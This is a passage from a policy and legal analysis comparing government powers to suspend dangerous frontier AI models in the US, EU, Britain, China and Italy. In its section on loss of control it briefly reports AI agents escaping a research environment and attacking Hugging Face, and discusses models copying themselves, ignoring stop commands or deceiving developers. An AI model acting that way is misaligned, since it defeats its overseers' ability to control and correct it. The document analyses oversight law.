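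A developer would get to court much sooner under the Kill Switch Act than under the FRONTIER Act, but the order would have no expiry date. The Secretary would not have to renew it, publish it or set conditions for lifting it, and the bill would leave every other federal power over the model in place. The better parts of the two bills could be combined quite easily.

### Anthropic's own draft

Anthropic's draft became public when Politico described it on 16 October 2026. It would let the government block a model only if there were a foreseeable and imminent danger that the model would kill or seriously injure more than 50 people, or do over $1 billion of damage. The danger would have to come from a biological weapon, a cyberattack or a model that escaped its developer's control.

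The Commerce Department would have to ask a judge of the federal district court in Washington to stop the model, according to Business Today's *Anthropic quietly pitches draft bill*. No other federal agency or officer could suspend the model's development, deployment or internal use. As reported, that ban is wider than the FRONTIER Act's exclusive clause because it applies whatever the reason for the suspension. The ban would probably have kept the June directive from taking effect without a judge's order.

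| | FRONTIER Act | AI Kill Switch Act | Anthropic's draft |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who stops the model | Commerce Secretary | Homeland Security Secretary | A judge, at Commerce's request |
| Trigger | A risk of more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or over $1 billion of property damage | An incident that has already happened, in some cases without any harm | A risk of more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or over $1 billion of damage |
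| Hearing before the order | Usually, but not if the danger is too urgent | Not required | Before the judge, unless the case is too urgent |
| Time limit | 45 days, then 90 days at a time | None | Not reported |
| First ordinary court review | After the final order | As soon as the order is made | Before the model stops |

The draft's list of dangers is shorter than the FRONTIER Act's. It apparently omits chemical, radiological and nuclear weapons, so a model that helped someone make nerve gas might not be covered. It is also shorter than the list in Anthropic's June policy framework, which had a fourth category for AI that speeds up AI development, according to Quartz (2026).

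Anthropic's draft would regulate Anthropic itself, among other companies, as The News International's *What Anthropic's draft AI bill would let Washington block?* points out. The company has also lost two models to a government order, so it has an obvious interest in making the next one harder to issue. That doesn't make the proposal wrong, and other parts of it would require developers to test their models, publish the results and submit to outside evaluators, who would have to report an imminent danger to the Commerce Department within 72 hours. Charlie Bullock of the Institute for Law & AI, a think tank, called the draft "pretty reasonable" but weaker than the FRONTIER Act, according to CNA's *Anthropic quietly pitches its own AI safety Bill to US lawmakers*.

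### Should an official or a judge decide?

Courts can act quickly too, although speed is the usual argument for letting an official decide. Under ordinary federal rules, a judge can issue a temporary restraining order within hours, without first hearing the other side if the harm would be immediate and irreparable. The order lasts up to 14 days, and the judge can normally extend it once. If Anthropic's draft doesn't change those rules, requiring a judge might delay an urgent order by only a few hours.

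The stronger argument for having an official issue the order, rather than a judge, is expertise. The Commerce Department has its own AI testers, some of the evidence may be secret, and the Secretary can issue a provisional order before testing is finished. A judge would start with neither the expertise nor the evidence. Most judges, warned that 50 people might die, would probably sign the order first and examine the evidence later, so involving a judge might do little for the company on the first night.

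Review by a judge becomes much more valuable after a few days, when both sides have had time to test the model. A federal judge can say that an alarming order was unnecessary more easily than a Commerce Secretary, who serves at the president's pleasure and may find it awkward to admit.

The best arrangement is probably for an official to act first and a judge to decide within about a week whether the order should continue. This would require only a modest change to the FRONTIER Act. Congress could keep the provisional order but let the district court review it from day seven, which would also stop a Secretary from avoiding review by letting the order lapse. Reuters' *US senators weigh requiring AI giants to commit to preventing catastrophe* (2026) reports that Senate negotiators were also considering a role for federal courts.

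### Is the threshold too high?

Mother Jones' *Anthropic's AI safety bill has an alarming threshold for government action* (2026) objects that the government could not act under Anthropic's draft if a model seemed likely to kill only a few people or to do less than $1 billion of damage. It also notes that the draft's list leaves out harms such as fraud. The FRONTIER Act uses the same numbers, so much of the criticism applies to it too.

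The criticism is fair, but a high threshold for shutting down a model would not make smaller harms legal. Prosecutors could still charge a fraudster who used the model, and victims could still sue. The criticism applies more strongly to Anthropic's draft, because its ban on suspensions by other agencies would apparently cover smaller dangers too. Under the FRONTIER Act, an agency could still use any other legal power it had against a model likely to kill ten people.

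*Anthropic Proposes Its Own AI Safety Bill* (Baker Botts, 2026) notes that none of the incidents leading AI companies have recently disclosed caused $1 billion of damage or widespread deaths. The power could still be useful, because the test is what a model might do rather than what it has done. But the Secretary would be predicting a disaster larger than any on record, and a developer's lawyers would certainly point this out.

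A lower threshold also has risks. If an official could shut down a model that might injure two people, almost any popular model would qualify, and the official could choose which ones to shut down for reasons unrelated to the danger. Millions of users might lose a service because of a danger that a small change could remove.

The FRONTIER Act makes this choice unnecessarily hard by using one threshold for every measure. The Secretary needs the same finding to block a single suspicious customer as to halt a company's research. A lower threshold for smaller restrictions would make more sense. A serious risk to a few people might justify disabling one ability for a week, and the $1 billion test could apply to taking the whole model offline.

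Some supporters of the bill want the government to be able to step in earlier. Fathom (2026), a non-profit that promotes independent verification of AI, asked for more tools to make companies close known safety gaps before a catastrophe is imminent. Fathom has an interest in the bill, which would create a market for the auditors it favours, but its point is a good one. The FRONTIER Act would let the Under Secretary order an extra assessment of the very largest developers at any time, but an assessment can find a problem without making the company fix it.

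Americans for Responsible Innovation (2026) and many other groups went further in a September letter to the Senate, asking for compulsory independent audits and mandatory safety standards written by the government itself. Under such standards, an official could often act on a breach long before the danger reached the emergency threshold. The government would still need an emergency power for a company like Ardley, which had met every standard.

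### Where the bills stand

No emergency power over frontier models had become law by 1 December 2026. In August, Representative Suhas Subramanyam, a co-sponsor of the FRONTIER Act, wanted to add language on containing AI systems and hoped for a committee vote in September (Kelley, 2026, *Lawmaker pushes for AI containment language in FRONTIER Act*). Saxena reports that by mid-September, Obernolte hoped for a hearing in November and a full House vote in December. Lieu also wanted Congress to pass the Kill Switch Act in 2026.

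In the Senate, Republican majority leader John Thune was negotiating a separate bill with Ted Cruz, who chairs the Commerce Committee, and the Democrat Amy Klobuchar. Their ideas included letting the Commerce Secretary demand proof that a developer was taking reasonable steps to prevent harm, and sending government auditors to test its products. At the end of September the talks were stalled, and Cruz said any committee vote would have to wait until after the election (Everett and Gold, 2026, *Bipartisan AI safety talks stall out in Senate*). The three senators later came close to proposing a bill, but disagreements with Anthropic put the deal on hold, according to a Punchbowl report relayed by Newsquawk (2026).

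Trump might refuse to sign even a bipartisan bill, since he said in September that existing powers were adequate.

The November elections have changed the politics of the FRONTIER Act. Lau and colleagues report that Trahan is rewriting it and may go ahead without Obernolte, who had not agreed to the changes. The new version would override only state laws that are less strict than the federal one. It would also require more incident reporting, as well as disclosures and audits when AI systems help build new models with little human involvement. None of the reported changes concerns section 8, so the new version could still let the Secretary keep a model offline for 45 days before a judge could examine the evidence.

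## What can regulators in Europe, Britain and China order?

The European Union already has the kind of power that Congress is still debating. Since 2 August 2026, the European Commission has been able to make the developer of a general-purpose AI model restrict the model or withdraw it from the European market. Chinese officials can suspend an AI service that the public uses. Britain has no power designed for dangerous AI models, and in September 2026 its government rejected a proposal to create one.

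### A market law with almost no licences

The EU's *Artificial Intelligence Act* (2024) regulates access to the European market but does not license developers, so anyone may start an AI company and train a model without asking permission. The company's duties depend on what it sells. The Act treats some uses as "high-risk", such as sorting job applicants or deciding who gets a loan. Once the rules on high-risk systems take effect, a provider will have to check that its system meets a list of requirements and mark it as compliant before selling it. Most providers will do this check themselves, so regulators will usually have no approval to revoke.

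A few AI systems, including those in some medical devices, will need a certificate from an outside inspection body. This certificate is close to a licence. It lasts at most five years, and the inspection body can suspend it if the system stops meeting the requirements and the provider doesn't correct this in time. A general-purpose model like Ardley's needs no certificate, so a European order against it would restrict a product rather than suspend a licence.

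### National powers over risky systems

Article 79 covers any AI system that threatens people's health, safety or fundamental rights. The officials in charge are each country's market surveillance authorities, which check products on sale there. The procedure has four steps:

1. If the authority has good reason to suspect a risk, it investigates whether the system complies with the Act.
2. If the system breaks the rules, the authority tells the company to correct, withdraw or recall it, usually within 15 working days at most.
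3. If the company doesn't act in time, the authority can provisionally ban or restrict the system in its own country, or have it withdrawn or recalled.
4. Other countries and the Commission then have three months to object, or 30 days if the system uses a practice that the Act bans. If nobody objects, the measure stands and the other countries must take similar steps. If somebody objects, the Commission decides.

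The danger starts the investigation, but the authority has to find a breach before it can give an order under this article.

Article 82 covers high-risk systems that comply with the Act but still endanger health, safety, fundamental rights or "other aspects of public interest protection". If a national authority investigates a system and finds such a risk, it must require the company to remove the risk by a deadline. The company has to correct every affected system it has supplied in the EU, and the Commission reviews whether the national measure was justified.

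This ground is based on harm, and it is broad because the Act doesn't define the other public interests. The remedy is less clear, because Article 82 requires only measures that end the risk, whereas Article 79 mentions withdrawal and recall. If a company could end the risk only by taking its system off the market, the authority could presumably require that.

The EU's general law on market surveillance, Regulation 2019/1020, also applies to AI systems. It requires authorities to withdraw or ban a product that poses a serious risk if nothing milder would work. A company normally gets at least ten working days to respond before an authority issues an order. In an urgent case the authority can act first, but it must then hear the company as soon as possible and promptly review the decision, an arrangement that would be familiar to American courts.

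Article 82 applies to very little in December 2026 because an amending law, the Digital Omnibus on AI, entered into force in July and postponed the high-risk duties. They will start on 2 December 2027 for systems such as hiring software and on 2 August 2028 for AI built into regulated products. Until then, Article 79 is useful mainly against banned practices, such as harmful manipulation, and breaches of the Act's transparency rules. Data-protection authorities have separate powers, which the Italian authority used against ChatGPT in 2023.

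The Act also has an override that relaxes its rules. Under Article 46, an authority can temporarily allow a company to sell a high-risk system before checks on it are finished, for exceptional reasons such as public security or protecting life. In an emergency, police and civil-protection services can start using a system first and apply for permission afterwards. If the authority refuses, they must stop at once and discard the results.

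### The Commission's power over general-purpose models

Articles 92 and 93 are the ones that would matter to Ardley. They cover general-purpose models and give the power to the Commission, acting through its AI Office, so developers don't deal with 27 national authorities. The strictest rules apply to models with "systemic risk". The Act presumes a model has this risk if its training used more than 10²⁵ operations, a tenth of the threshold in the FRONTIER Act bill.

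*Toward a Federal Framework* (2026), from the Washington think tank CSIS, notes that the Commission can also designate smaller models. The paper finds that the European rules cover more models, risks and kinds of harm than American state laws do. These harms include disrupted infrastructure, violations of rights and environmental damage.

Under Article 92, the AI Office can evaluate a model to check whether its provider complies with the Act, if the provider's documents don't provide enough information to tell. It can also investigate systemic risk even if it doesn't suspect a breach, particularly after a warning from the Act's panel of independent scientists. The Commission can demand access to the model, including its source code, and appoint outside experts to test it.

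Article 93 then allows the Commission to "request" three kinds of measures where necessary and appropriate:

- steps to comply with the provider's duties under the Act;
- measures to reduce a risk, if an evaluation has raised a "serious and substantiated concern" about systemic risk;
- restricting the model's availability, withdrawing it or recalling it.

A provider that ignores a request faces a fine of up to 3 per cent of its worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. This makes a request much like an order, though the Commission can't switch off a model itself.

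The first measure requires a breach, the second requires only a risk, and the third, withdrawal, has no separate condition. The Commission could argue that it may withdraw a model whenever this is necessary and appropriate. A developer would reply that withdrawal is only the harshest remedy for a breach or for a risk that an evaluation has already confirmed. The developer's reading is probably safer, because EU courts require measures to be proportionate and would find it odd if the Commission needed less evidence to ban a model than to ask for a better filter. Under either reading, the Commission could withdraw a model even if its developer had complied with its obligations.

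The difference between breach and harm is small here, as it is under the broad duty in Jayapal's charter plan, because Article 55 requires providers of these models to assess and mitigate systemic risks. Ardley is already working on a fix, so the Commission would do better to rely on the danger than on a breach.

Speed is a bigger problem for the Commission. It can't rely on systemic risk until it has done an evaluation, and the AI Office must consult a board of national representatives before starting one. The Act sets no minimum length for the evaluation, and Article 93 has nothing like the FRONTIER Act's provisional order. The Commission's order also has no expiry date, so a developer might have to negotiate a return to the market or sue in the EU's General Court. It would have two months to sue, and the order would stay in force unless the court suspended it.

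The Act encourages negotiation by allowing the AI Office to hold a "structured dialogue" with the provider before making a request. If the provider offers commitments to reduce the risk, the Commission can make them legally binding and close the matter. The June 2026 directive ended similarly, except that under the Act a formal decision would record what the company had to do.

The Commission's power covers models on the market and generally doesn't reach research and development before release. The Act doesn't require a built-in off switch. California's legislature passed a bill in 2024 that would have required developers to be able to shut their models down completely, but the governor vetoed it. CSIS says this duty went well beyond anything the European law's negotiators considered, and that newer bills in California, Illinois, Michigan and New York leave it out.

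### The kill switch proposed in Britain

Britain has no equivalent of the AI Act, so supporters of a shutdown power tried to add one to the *Cyber Security and Resilience Bill*, which updates the 2018 rules that protect essential services from hackers and extends them to large data centres. Alex Sobel, a Labour MP, proposed a clause that would let ministers shut down data centres or the AI systems they run. Eleven other MPs signed it, including Conservatives. In Parallel Parliament's *Preparedness for National Emergencies Debate* (2026), Sobel argued that Britain could not "pull the plug" if an AI system attacked its networks or took over its data centres.

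UK Parliament's *Amendment NC12 to Cyber Security and Resilience (Network and Information Systems) Bill* (2026) would require a minister, before acting, to have reasonable grounds to believe that something had compromised an important computer network, that an AI system running in a data centre had caused or contributed to this, and that the result posed a "catastrophic risk". It defines that as a reasonable likelihood of large-scale disruption to essential services, significant damage to national security, or severe, large-scale harm to human life. Unlike the American bills, it sets no fixed number of deaths.

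The clause doesn't require a breach. But like the American AI Kill Switch Act, it applies only once something has gone wrong, so a British minister could not have used it on the day Ardley reported the danger.

Sobel's clause is stronger on preparation. Data centres would have to install any equipment needed to obey a shutdown order, keep a secure line to the government and hold regular emergency exercises. Before reopening, they would have to report on the incident and take measures to prevent another. Neglecting these duties would be an offence.

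The minister would have to report each shutdown to Parliament within seven days and try to arrange a debate, but the shutdown itself would have no time limit. The clause also allows a challenge in the High Court, which could cancel or change the government's requirements and award compensation. But the clause ties this right to enforcement action, such as officials closing a building because they suspect an offence. A company that obeyed the original direction would apparently have to use ordinary judicial review, where compensation is much harder to get.

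Even if Parliament had passed the clause, it would only have allowed ministers to write regulations creating the power. A government that disliked the idea could have chosen not to write them.

The clause seems never to have entered the bill. Westminster Brief's *Cyber Security and Resilience (Network and Information Systems) Bill* (2026) records that MPs debated it on 16 June. In September the Liberal Democrat peer Lord Clement-Jones proposed a similar power in the House of Lords because ministers still lacked a clear one. The government rejected the idea that month, according to LBC's *UK Government rejects call for ‘kill switch’ to stop attack* (2026). A spokesperson said that Britain "cannot simply turn AI off" and that blocking a model there would not stop people developing or misusing it elsewhere.

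As the government says, a British order would do little about a model running in Virginia. But Sobel's main example is an AI system causing havoc from a data centre in London, and turning off those machines could help a great deal, even if the same model stayed online abroad. A better objection is that closing a data centre might also cut off hospitals and banks that use it, and the clause doesn't expressly require the minister to weigh this. Sobel also planned a separate bill to stop the development of superintelligent AI, according to TechRadar's *Lords call for a 'kill switch' on powerful AI systems*, but bills from individual MPs seldom pass without government support.

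Another Clement-Jones proposal came closer to licensing law. It would have let the AI Security Institute, the government's testing body, set safety standards for certain frontier systems and have a system suspended if it failed to meet them. The text, in UK Parliament's *Running List of All Amendments in Grand Committee* (2026), requires both a material risk to essential services and a failure to meet the standards. Ardley could therefore have kept its model online by showing that it met the standards, at least until the Institute changed them.

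### What British ministers wanted instead

In August the government proposed a power of its own in the same list of amendments. It would let ministers issue "vendor-related directions" ordering providers of essential services to stop using a supplier's product or remove it from their systems. A minister would have to judge that the product could create a risk to national security and that the direction was necessary and proportionate. The power would cover suppliers anywhere in the world, even if they had done nothing wrong.

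A minister could use this power to order electricity companies and hospitals to disconnect Ardley's model if using it put their own networks at risk. The model would stay available to everyone else, including criminals, so the order would do little to protect these services from an outside attack.

The minister would first have to consult both the customer and the supplier, as far as practicable, unless doing so would harm national security. The UK Supreme Court applied roughly the same rule to Bank Mellat. The government would normally publish a notice of each direction and report the annual total to Parliament, though it could leave out anything that might harm national security. But the minister could also order a company to keep a direction secret, and that company might then have trouble finding other affected customers to support a challenge.

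At a committee meeting in February, a Liberal Democrat MP had already proposed letting ministers order organisations to "remove, disable or modify hardware, software or other facilities", according to TheyWorkForYou's *Clause 43* (2026).

After the summer's attack by AI agents on Hugging Face, ministers went further. They tabled a clause on AI incidents on 19 October and said that detailed rules and a consultation with industry would follow, according to Telecompaper's *UK govt moves to enhance protections against AI cyber threats*. People who have read the clause describe its scope differently. Smith (2026), in *Britain is quietly seeking powers over foreign AI firms*, says it would let the government inspect AI companies anywhere, make them test their models and punish those that refuse. Miller, who works for a company that monitors AI agents, describes in *Cyber security* a narrower power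 to gather information after an agent escapes human control and causes an incident. He adds that a minister could not immediately give MPs an example of what it would cover.

Neither writer describes a power to suspend a model. Even on Smith's reading, the clause could not be used against a developer that cooperated with every inspection and test, whatever the tests revealed. MPs debated the amended bill later in the autumn, and it had apparently not yet become law.

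### Could ministers use the Civil Contingencies Act?

The *Civil Contingencies Act 2004*, Britain's general emergency law, lets the government make temporary regulations in an emergency. With a few exceptions, these can do whatever an act of Parliament could do, including banning particular activities and confiscating property, with or without compensation. An emergency includes an event or situation that threatens serious damage to human welfare, for example by killing people or by disrupting energy, money, communications or health services.

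The emergency need not have started if it is about to occur, which is an important difference from Sobel's clause. The government could argue that a model offering working attacks on hospital software is already a "situation" that threatens serious damage. The regulations could then require Ardley or internet providers to block British users' access. Ardley would reply that nobody suffers until a criminal chooses to use the model, and that nobody has shown this is about to happen.

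The Act has several safeguards:

- Ministers must be satisfied that the measure is urgent and that ordinary law would be too slow or too weak.
- The measure must be in proportion to the emergency and compatible with human rights.
- The regulations lapse unless both Houses of Parliament approve them within seven days of receiving them.
- They expire after 30 days at most, though the government can make new ones.
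- A court can strike them down.

These safeguards are better than those in Sobel's clause, which has no expiry date and requires only a debate in Parliament. But a data centre that has never practised an emergency shutdown may carry one out badly. The Act also becomes harder to use as Parliament creates more ordinary powers, because ministers must show that ordinary law is inadequate. They would struggle to do so if a vendor-related direction could solve the problem.

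Ministers have been very reluctant to use the Act. Even during the Covid-19 pandemic, they asked Parliament for a new law instead of making emergency regulations under the Act. Parliament can pass an urgent law in a few days, which might be quick enough for a model like Ardley's but not for an attack already spreading through the power grid.

### Filing and suspension in China

Of the three, only China requires developers to get something like a licence for a public chatbot. Its *Interim Measures for the Management of Generative Artificial Intelligence Services* took effect in August 2023. Before launching a service that could influence public opinion or mobilise people, a provider must complete a security assessment and file its algorithm with the Cyberspace Administration of China, the internet regulator. Companies that use a model only for research or internally are exempt.

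This is officially a filing, but in practice it works as a licence for the service, because officials review and test the service and can refuse to complete the filing. The regulator had completed filings for 302 services by the end of 2024.

A technical standard from 2024 shows what the assessment covers. The provider needs a bank of at least 2,000 test questions, and at least 90 per cent of the model's answers to a sample of at least 1,000 must be acceptable. The model must also refuse at least 95 per cent of a set of forbidden questions and no more than 5 per cent of a set of harmless ones. The risks listed in the standard are mostly about content, including politics, discrimination and privacy. A model that is very good at finding software flaws could probably still pass, because the test measures its answers on sensitive subjects.

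The main suspension power, in Article 21 of the Measures, applies only when a provider breaks the rules. Where no other law sets a punishment, officials can warn the provider and order it to correct the problem. If it refuses, or the case is serious, they can suspend the service. China's *Cybersecurity Law* adds heavier penalties for serious breaches, including closing a website or revoking a business permit. If a foreign service breaks the rules, the regulator can have it blocked.

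Officials have used these powers on small companies. In 2024 the internet regulator in Jiulongpo, a district of Chongqing, reportedly made a website suspend its AI writing tool for 15 days because it had produced banned content. The site also had to stop posting new material and improve its checks. Limiting the suspension to one function and a short, fixed period was sensible, though the order punished a breach and did not deal with a catastrophic danger.

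Article 22 of China's 2023 rules on "deep synthesis" is a lesser-known provision based on harm. The rules cover AI-generated text as well as fake images and voices. When officials find that a service has a relatively large information-security risk, they can make the provider suspend new registrations, updates or "other related services" until it has removed the danger. The article doesn't mention a breach or set a time limit. It also doesn't define a large risk, so a provider would find it hard to argue that its own risk was too small.

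The harm-based rule may also give companies fewer procedural rights. Under Chinese law, a company has the right to request a hearing before officials punish it by ordering it to stop business. Officials could say that a precautionary suspension is not a punishment and skip the hearing. The company can sue, but the order normally stays in force during the lawsuit.

Article 8 of China's *Administrative Licensing Law* requires officials to compensate the holder of a formal licence if they withdraw it in the public interest because circumstances have changed. That is more generous than American law. But a provider that has only a filing may not qualify for compensation, even though it could not lawfully have launched without that filing.

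Chinese companies also restrict their products without any published order. During the national university entrance exams in June 2025, several popular chatbots, including those from Tencent and ByteDance, stopped answering questions about photographs to prevent cheating. The companies had broken no rule, and it is not publicly known whether officials asked them to do it. But the episode shows how quickly major companies can turn off one function when the government's wishes are clear.

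### Can a compliant developer be stopped?

All three governments have some way to act against a developer that has followed the rules, but only China has a harm-based power that is both in force and quick to use.

| Power | What it stops | Does it need a breach? | Position in December 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| EU, Article 79 | A product | Yes | In force, but most high-risk duties have not started |
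| EU, Article 82 | A high-risk product | No | Little effect before December 2027 |
| EU, Article 93 | A general-purpose model | Not always | In force |
| Britain, Sobel's clause | A data centre or AI system, neither of which needs a licence | No, but something must already have gone wrong | Rejected by the government |
| Britain, vendor-related directions | Use of a product by essential services | No | Proposed by the government |
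| Britain, Civil Contingencies Act | Almost any activity | No | In force |
| China, generative AI rules | A public service that has something like a licence | Yes | In force |
| China, deep-synthesis rules | All or part of a service | No | In force |

Suppose Ardley offers its model in all three places on the day it reports the danger. Chinese officials could suspend the service that afternoon under the deep-synthesis rules, and Ardley would be unlikely to get it restored until they were satisfied. The Commission could ask Ardley to restrict the model, but a binding request would first require an evaluation, which would probably take weeks. Ardley might have finished its fix by then. British ministers would most likely telephone the company and ask for help, because they have always avoided using the only legal power they have.

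China can act faster because its rules are vague and its review is weak, so its system is a poor example for a country that wants to protect developers from arbitrary orders. The EU has better legal tests and better courts but lacks a fast first step. It could add one by letting the Commission restrict an AI model for a week or two on preliminary evidence while the AI Office completes its evaluation.

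A regulator's power depends as much on where the developer is based as on the wording of these laws. Ardley is an American company, and an order from Brussels or London would normally remove its model from only one market. A criminal could still use it by disguising his location or working from somewhere else. An American order can reach the company's own servers, as happened in June, when users in Britain and other foreign countries lost access to Fable 5. In a Commons debate that month, the MP Chi Onwurah cited this loss as evidence that Britain depends too heavily on decisions made abroad, according to Westminster Brief.

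That dependence also increases the harm that shutdown powers can do to Europe and Britain. Smith cites research by the Centre for the Governance of AI finding that companies delayed or withheld 7 per cent of model releases in Britain and 11 per cent in the EU, compared with the United States. She blames regulation, though a company may have other reasons to launch at home first. If a developer expects sudden orders in a small market, it can launch there last. Firms there that repair software will then get the best tools later than attackers do.

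## Are loss of human control, invasion of privacy and weapons use sufficient grounds?

Each of these harms can justify stopping a model, but only where a statute defines it in terms that officials can check. The American emergency bills include loss of control and help with weapons, but not privacy. Italy, however, has used privacy law to block several chatbots, including ChatGPT and DeepSeek.

An official who relies on any of these harms has to define it, produce evidence of it and show that the model would contribute to it. A claim that a model "threatens humanity" does not meet the first requirement, because nobody could say what would prove it wrong.

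### What "human sovereignty" could mean

"Human sovereignty" can mean that people keep control of AI systems, that individuals make their own decisions, or that a country does not depend on foreign technology. Only control of AI systems is a test for an emergency order in the bills before Congress.

The FRONTIER Act text from the U.S. House of Representatives lists a model "evading control" of its developer or a user as one route to catastrophe. An official can check a company's records for signs that a model left its test environment, copied itself to another machine, or carried on after an engineer told it to stop. OpenAI's agents seem to have evaded control in this sense in July, when they broke out of a research environment and attacked Hugging Face.

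Because the bill mentions users but does not define "control", a chatbot that refuses to help a customer make a bomb is, literally, outside that customer's control. The refusal could not lead to an order, because it creates no risk of catastrophe, but the drafters could avoid this odd result by referring only to instructions that the user is entitled to give.

The bill's reporting rules cover loss of control more broadly. Developers would have to report any loss of control of a frontier model, even if nobody was hurt. They would also have to report unauthorised access to a model's weights, and any deception by a model that undermined its developer's controls and materially increased the catastrophic risk. *Congress moves at tech pace*, a commentary by a writer who is not a lawyer, concludes that the government would learn a lot but could act only on large events.

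That is reasonable for a minor escape with an obvious cause. But an escape is some of the best evidence that another may follow, and the Commerce Secretary could not act on that evidence under the emergency power unless the next escape might be catastrophic. Congress could add a lesser power for these cases, such as the power to cut the model off from the internet until the developer has explained what happened.

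**Personal autonomy** is harder to test. The EU's AI Act bans some harmful manipulation, and CSIS lists large-scale manipulation among the risks that European law covers and the American bills do not. To prove manipulation, an authority would need evidence that a system had changed people's behaviour and that the change left them worse off. A company could answer that advertisers and politicians try to change people's behaviour every day.

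Protecting a state's independence is a poor ground for suspension. A country can depend on a foreign model without the developer doing anything wrong, and suspending the model would immediately cut off the service the country depends on. The vendor-related directions that British ministers have proposed use a narrower test of whether a supplier's product could create a risk to national security. An official can apply that test using evidence about the product.

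### Can anyone prove that control is about to fail?

Predicting an escape is much harder than proving one afterwards, which mostly requires reading logs. The Institute for Security and Technology's *Democratic Governance of Frontier AI* (2026), a critique of another proposed framework, points out that there are no agreed methods for evaluating loss of control, or even a model's ability to help with cyberattacks and weapons of mass destruction. The framework it critiques left the Commerce Department's testing centre to develop the methods later, together with the companies it would be measuring.

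In 2023, Anderljung and colleagues warned that AI models might use deception to evade human control. They were unsure whether models would develop that way, but thought it would be rash to dismiss the possibility. The escapes of 2026 make the danger much more credible, but they don't show how likely any particular model is to cause a disaster.

To estimate the chance that loss of control leads to disaster, an official would have to multiply several guesses. Suppose there is a 10 per cent chance that a model escapes this year, a 20 per cent chance that nobody stops it in time, and a 10 per cent chance that it then causes a disaster. The overall chance is 0.2 per cent, or one in 500. If each guess could be three times too high or too low, the true figure could be anywhere from less than 0.01 per cent to more than 5 per cent. Experts could disagree in good faith about whether the risk is negligible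 or an emergency.

According to the Office of Rep. Lori Trahan's *Section-by-Section Summary*, a licensed outside auditor who decided that a model posed an imminent catastrophic risk would have to refer it to the Commerce Secretary within 72 hours. The referral would be persuasive evidence, because the auditor would have seen the developer's unredacted records and would have a commercial reason not to upset its client. However, only the very largest developers would need such an auditor.

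### How Italy used privacy law to block ChatGPT

Article 58 of the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), the EU's main privacy law, lets each country's data-protection authority warn a company, order it to comply, fine it, or temporarily or permanently limit its use of personal data, including by banning it. Using personal data requires no licence, so such a ban is not a licence suspension, but it can still take a chatbot offline because a chatbot can hardly serve people without handling their data.

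If a company operates across the EU, the authority in the country where it has its main European office normally takes the lead. Article 66 lets another country's authority act alone when it sees an urgent need to protect people's rights. That authority's measures apply only in its own country and last three months at most. Like the public-interest exception in section 558, Article 66 relaxes the procedure but does not create a new kind of order.

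The Italian authority moved against ChatGPT ten days after a data leak on 20 March 2023. According to Liguori and Foco (2023), in *The Italian Data Protection Authority orders the temporary limitation*, it found that OpenAI:

- had not told people how it used their personal data;
- had no proper legal basis for training its models on that data;
- produced inaccurate information about people;
- did not check users' ages, although its own terms required them to be at least 13.

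The authority's president signed the order alone on 30 March, and his colleagues ratified it on 8 April. The order relied on Article 58 and took effect when OpenAI received it. OpenAI had no EU office at the time that could have made another country's authority the lead, so the Italian authority did not need Article 66. The company blocked users in Italy. On 3 April it asked for a meeting, which was held by video on 5 April.

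The authority's next decision, Garante Privacy's *Provvedimento dell'11 aprile 2023* (2023), set the conditions for ending the ban. OpenAI had until 30 April to explain on its website how it used data, let people object to that use, and add an age check for Italian users. It also had to offer a way to correct false information about people, or to delete their data if correction was technically impossible. Tasks with later deadlines included a plan for proper age verification, due by 31 May, and a public information campaign. ChatGPT was back in Italy on 28 April (Chan, 2023, *ChatGPT is back in Italy after OpenAI met regulators’ privacy demands*).

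The ban looks somewhat heavy-handed, because most of these conditions were modest and the authority could have ordered them without first taking the service offline. But the ban brought OpenAI to a meeting within a week and, unlike the June 2026 directive, the list specified exactly what the company had to do to get back online.

### What the court in Rome decided

In November 2024 the Italian authority fined OpenAI €15 million over the launch of ChatGPT. Tribunale di Roma (2026), a court of first instance, annulled the fine on 18 March 2026 because the wrong authority had imposed it. The Irish authority had recognised OpenAI's Irish subsidiary as the company's European base in February 2024, while the Italian case was still open. The judge held that the case should then have moved to Ireland. The Italian authority had sent over only the ongoing breaches and kept the ones it considered finished,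 but the judge found no legal basis for this distinction.

She did not decide whether OpenAI had broken the privacy rules, and she was not asked to rule on the 2023 ban. Her judgment mentions Article 66, which covers urgent cases, as an exception to the rule that the lead authority decides, but she found that a fine was not urgent. So the Italian authority could probably still block an AI service in an emergency, but a company with an Irish base would deal with the Irish authority after the three months.

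*Establish, Then Escape?* criticises the judgment for opening a gap in enforcement, because a company could launch a product from abroad, break the rules, and open an office in a different country before the first regulator finishes its case. The article calls the fine at issue the only GDPR fine ever imposed on a generative-AI launch. The temporary ban achieved more than the fine, since it changed how the service worked within a month.

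### DeepSeek ignored part of its ban

The Italian authority acted even faster against DeepSeek, a Chinese chatbot company. It asked DeepSeek for information on 28 January 2025. The company replied the next day that it had no plans to enter the Italian market, had removed its app from Italian app stores, and was not subject to the GDPR. The authority banned it from using Italians' data a day later.

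Garante Privacy's *Provvedimento del 30 gennaio 2025* (2025) lists the breaches, including a privacy policy available only in English, the lack of a representative in the EU, and the storage of users' data in China without the safeguards that the GDPR requires. The order calls the ban "definitive" but also says that the investigation is unfinished. It also seems to have been written in haste, since it cites a privacy policy dated 5 December 2025, ten months after the order, which is presumably an error for 2024.

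The ban only partly worked. Longo reports in *Deepseek, here's how the Privacy Guarantor wants to block it (for real)* that people who already had the app could still use it and that the website stayed open. *DeepSeek One Year Later* (2026) lists investigations that followed in twelve other European countries. DeepSeek had the right to challenge the order in an Italian court, but no court appears to have ruled on it.

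Both bans were breach-based, and the breaches were easy to prove. Anyone could see on the website that a notice was missing, without testing the model. The link to the service was also clear, because the company itself was collecting the data. A breach-based ban wouldn't help much with Ardley, whose model is dangerous for reasons unrelated to how the company handles its users' data. If a criminal used the model to steal hospital records, the criminal would be the one misusing them. If a data-protection authority blocked Ardley over a defective privacy notice when its real concern was cyberattacks, it would repeat the mistake of the June 2026 directive by using a law meant for something else.

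American law has weaker tools for protecting privacy. The Federal Trade Commission can act against unfair or deceptive practices, and its 2023 settlement with the pharmacy chain Rite Aid barred the company from using facial recognition for surveillance for five years. That case also depended on alleged violations. Under the FRONTIER Act, a leak of 100 million medical records would not in itself count as a catastrophic risk. The government might argue that the records were "intangible property" worth more than $1 billion, but it would then be protecting the company that owned the database rather than the patients.

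### Helping a criminal and supplying an army

The term "weapons use" covers both a model that gives a stranger instructions for making nerve gas and a company that sells software to an army, so a law that simply banned AI for weapons would treat them alike.

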